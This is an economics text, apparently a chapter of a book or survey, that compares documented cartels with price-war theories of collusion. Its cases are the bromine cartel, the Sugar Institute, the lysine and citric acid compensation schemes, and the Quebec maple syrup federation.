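Letters sometimes show what firms believed when they started a price war, which price statistics cannot show. Levenstein read the archives from 1885 to 1914 of the cartel in bromine, a chemical used mainly in sedatives. American and German producers agreed to stay out of each other's markets, and a pool bought the American output and sold it through two large drug manufacturers. The industry cooperated about 80 percent of the time. During the pool of 1891 to 1902, the average price was almost double the price Levenstein calculates for one-period competition in quantities.

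Six price wars interrupted this cooperation.

| Price war | Central cause, according to Levenstein | Total fall in price | Length in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1886–1887 | Bargaining | 6% | 22 |
| 1888 | Monitoring | 4% | 12 |
| 1891–1892 | Bargaining | 39% | 82 |
| 1902 | Monitoring | 43% | 6 |
| 1903 | Bargaining | 0% | 21 |
| 1905–1908 | Bargaining | 57% | 201 |

The two wars over monitoring took up 18 of the 344 weeks of price war. In 1888, the Germans found American bromides in Europe and concluded that the Americans had broken the agreement. Customers may have bought the goods in the United States and resold them. In 1902, the Dow Chemical Company signed contracts with two new distributors, and the old ones took this as a sign that Dow would undercut them. In neither case does anyone seem to have intended to cheat.

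This resembles the theory in that the firms fought although all had probably complied. But Green and Porter's firms know that nobody has cheated and fight to keep the threat credible, whereas the bromine producers fought because they suspected one another, and stopped once an exchange of letters had cleared up the misunderstanding. Levenstein describes these wars as short and mild, which fits 1888 better than 1902, when the price fell by 43 percent, though only for six weeks. In both wars the price stayed above the level of one-period competition. Green and Porter's model assumes that it falls to that level, and the harsher punishments of Abreu and colleagues would require it to fall further. Levenstein's companion article, *Price Wars and the Stability of Collusion* (1997), does find support for several other predictions of Green and Porter's model.

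The longest price wars began when firms openly cut prices to get a better deal, not because of a noisy signal, although Levenstein thinks that monitoring problems prolonged them. In 1905 the Germans offered bromides in New York at half the market price to drive Dow out of Europe, where Dow had been selling despite a promise not to. Dow stockpiled its powder instead of matching the price at home, and shipped what it could to Europe, where prices were higher. The war ended after more than three years with an agreement in which the Germans paid Dow up to $32,000 a year to stay out of Europe. Dow therefore got better terms after breaking the agreement, whereas in the theory a firm that does so is worse off.

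Threats influenced decisions. Dow's predecessor, the Midland Chemical Company, never joined the pool but cooperated with it through its own contracts with the distributors. When Midland considered ending this cooperation in 1896, the distributors said they had 800,000 pounds of bromine in storage and would put it on the market if Midland did so. Midland checked the pool's books and then signed a contract that limited it to 200,000 pounds a year, although it could make more than 350,000. The First World War made German retaliation impossible, and Dow offered bromides to two British firms as early as 3 August 1914.

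The later agreement with the Germans also provided for price wars as a punishment, but the firms never used them. When they suspected cheating, they tried to find the culprit. They analysed bromides found on the wrong continent to identify the maker, and Dow paid an informant to report on producers along the Ohio River. Dow also arranged for an American purity standard below the European one, which made it easier to tell American from German goods. Suspected cheaters then made payments into bank accounts. Levenstein compares these payments to the shifts in future profit in the theory of Fudenberg and colleagues. However, the firms created the information that made such payments possible, whereas in the theory the signal is exogenous.

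Much of this evidence comes from Dow's own papers, so it covers Dow's reasoning more fully than the Germans'. The distinction between monitoring and bargaining also depends on a historian's judgement. Still, that judgement rests on what the firms wrote at the time, and the price series alone would not have shown that an exchange of letters ended the price war of 1902.

Levenstein found a closer match to Green and Porter's mechanism in industries where a merger had created one dominant firm. For example, when International Paper's sales dropped in 1905, it cut its price sharply, and higher prices soon returned. The match is still imperfect because International Paper was reacting to its own sales, while the firms in Green and Porter's model are equals that react to a shared price.

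### The Sugar Institute

American sugar refiners exchanged information through a trade association, the Sugar Institute, from the late 1920s until the Supreme Court ruled against its practices in 1936. In *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, Genesove and Mullin object to models in which a trade association simply passes on verifiable data, because its members must decide what to report and how to make the system work.

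In a 2001 article based on notes from the institute's weekly meetings, the same two economists found that the refiners standardised their business practices to make secret price cuts easier to notice, rather than fixing prices or outputs. At the meetings, members discussed whether anyone had cheated and explained actions that others might mistake for cheating. Cheating did happen but provoked only limited retaliation.

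The refiners' cartel differed from the price-war model in two ways. Some refiners did cheat, and the others responded mildly. Their meetings also let them reduce the noise in their information before acting on it. Talking can't always settle whether someone cheated, because a cheater has an incentive to offer an innocent explanation, but it can prevent some price wars over misunderstandings like those in the bromine cartel.

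### Compensation instead of price wars

Five companies that controlled most of the world's production of lysine, an animal feed additive, colluded from the early 1990s until mid-1995. They negotiated prices privately with industrial buyers, so a firm could not see what its rivals charged or sold. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, describe how the cartel dealt with this problem.

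- It gave each firm a quota. For 1992, Ajinomoto could sell 73,500 tons worldwide and Archer Daniels Midland 48,000.
- Each firm reported its sales to an Ajinomoto employee, who compiled a monthly scorecard and distributed it at quarterly meetings.
- A firm that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from firms that had sold less.

A similar cartel in citric acid used yearly "buy-backs". At a meeting in November 1991, its members decided that Haarmann and Reimer should buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland, and the purchase seems to have gone ahead. Cartels in vitamins, choline chloride, sorbates and several other products also compensated members that had sold too little. An earlier example is the International Steel Agreement of 1926, under which a country paid $4 for each ton above its quota and received $2 for each ton below it.

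As long as the price is above the cost of production, buying from a rival transfers profit to it. Such transfers discourage undercutting. Suppose each of five firms pays 8 cents for every pound it sells, and the other four share the payment equally. A firm that takes a one-pound sale from a rival pays 8 cents and loses the 2 cents it would have received from that rival, so the sale costs it an extra 10 cents. Over a whole period, each firm pays 10 cents for each pound it sells above a fifth of total sales, or receives 10 cents for each pound below. Every firm therefore sets its price as if its production cost were 10 cents a pound higher, so prices rise, while the payments cancel out across the cartel.

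A firm that sold too much compensates the firms that lost sales, whether it cheated or was lucky with its customers. Nobody has to decide which, and cooperation continues. In a price war, those firms would have lost even more.

The arrangement requires an agreed division of the market and a sales figure for each firm, which gives firms a reason to underreport their sales. In the example, a firm saves 8 cents for each pound it hides. Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons of lysine from the cartel's auditors, and another member, Cheil, admitted giving "misleading" figures. An auditor can verify a sale from an invoice, but no document proves that a firm made no other sales. Even so, later checks found that the figures exchanged in the carbonless paper cartel were accurate.

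Harrington and Skrzypacz show how firms could have a reason to report their sales honestly. In their model, total demand varies at random and does not depend on the firms' prices. The cartel is more likely to break down when total reported sales are low, so a firm that hides a sale saves on its payment but raises the risk of a breakdown. If the firms knew total demand exactly, missing sales would prove that somebody had lied, and honest firms would never have to carry out the punishment. When demand is uncertain, a low total may only reflect low demand, so the cartel sometimes collapses even though every firm reported truthfully.

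Collective punishment therefore returns at the reporting stage, because the total does not show who hid sales. Its cost can be large. When firms add a fixed margin to their costs, the share of the gain from collusion lost in this way is

(n − 1) × (highest demand − average demand) / average demand,

where n is the number of firms. With five firms, the loss is 21 percent if average demand is 95 percent of its maximum and 44 percent if it is 90 percent. At 80 percent nothing is left. Greater patience does not reduce these losses. Harrington and Skrzypacz think that unexpected swings in demand are small in most cartel markets, since firms can anticipate growth and the business cycle.

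The records support some parts of this account better than others. Quotas, reports and compensating purchases appear in the documents of many cartels, but Harrington and Skrzypacz found little evidence that members discussed what would make the cartel collapse. Even the steel agreement did not state what would happen if a country refused to pay. The records also omit the price at which firms sold to one another, so the size of the transfers is unknown.

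Most of the modern cases come from European Commission decisions, so they involve cartels that were caught. Scorecards, meetings and purchases from rivals leave evidence that investigators can find, while firms that only watch a market price and react to it leave much less. Compensation may therefore be less common among cartels in general than among convicted ones. This problem is smaller for the railway and bromine cartels, which did not need to hide at first, but they are well known partly because their records survived.

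### A cartel with thousands of members

The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, which Sugaya and Wolitzky cite as an example of targeted sanctions, shows that monitoring individuals can work in a group far too large for the price-war model. Producers who break its rules risk searches, fines, legal action and the loss of their syrup.

Unlike the lysine producers, the federation has government backing. The law gives it the power to impound syrup and ultimately seize farms, so its members' obedience is weak evidence that a large group could enforce such penalties by itself. The case supports the theory more narrowly, on the choice of penalty, because even with legal backing the federation collects information about each producer and punishes the offender.
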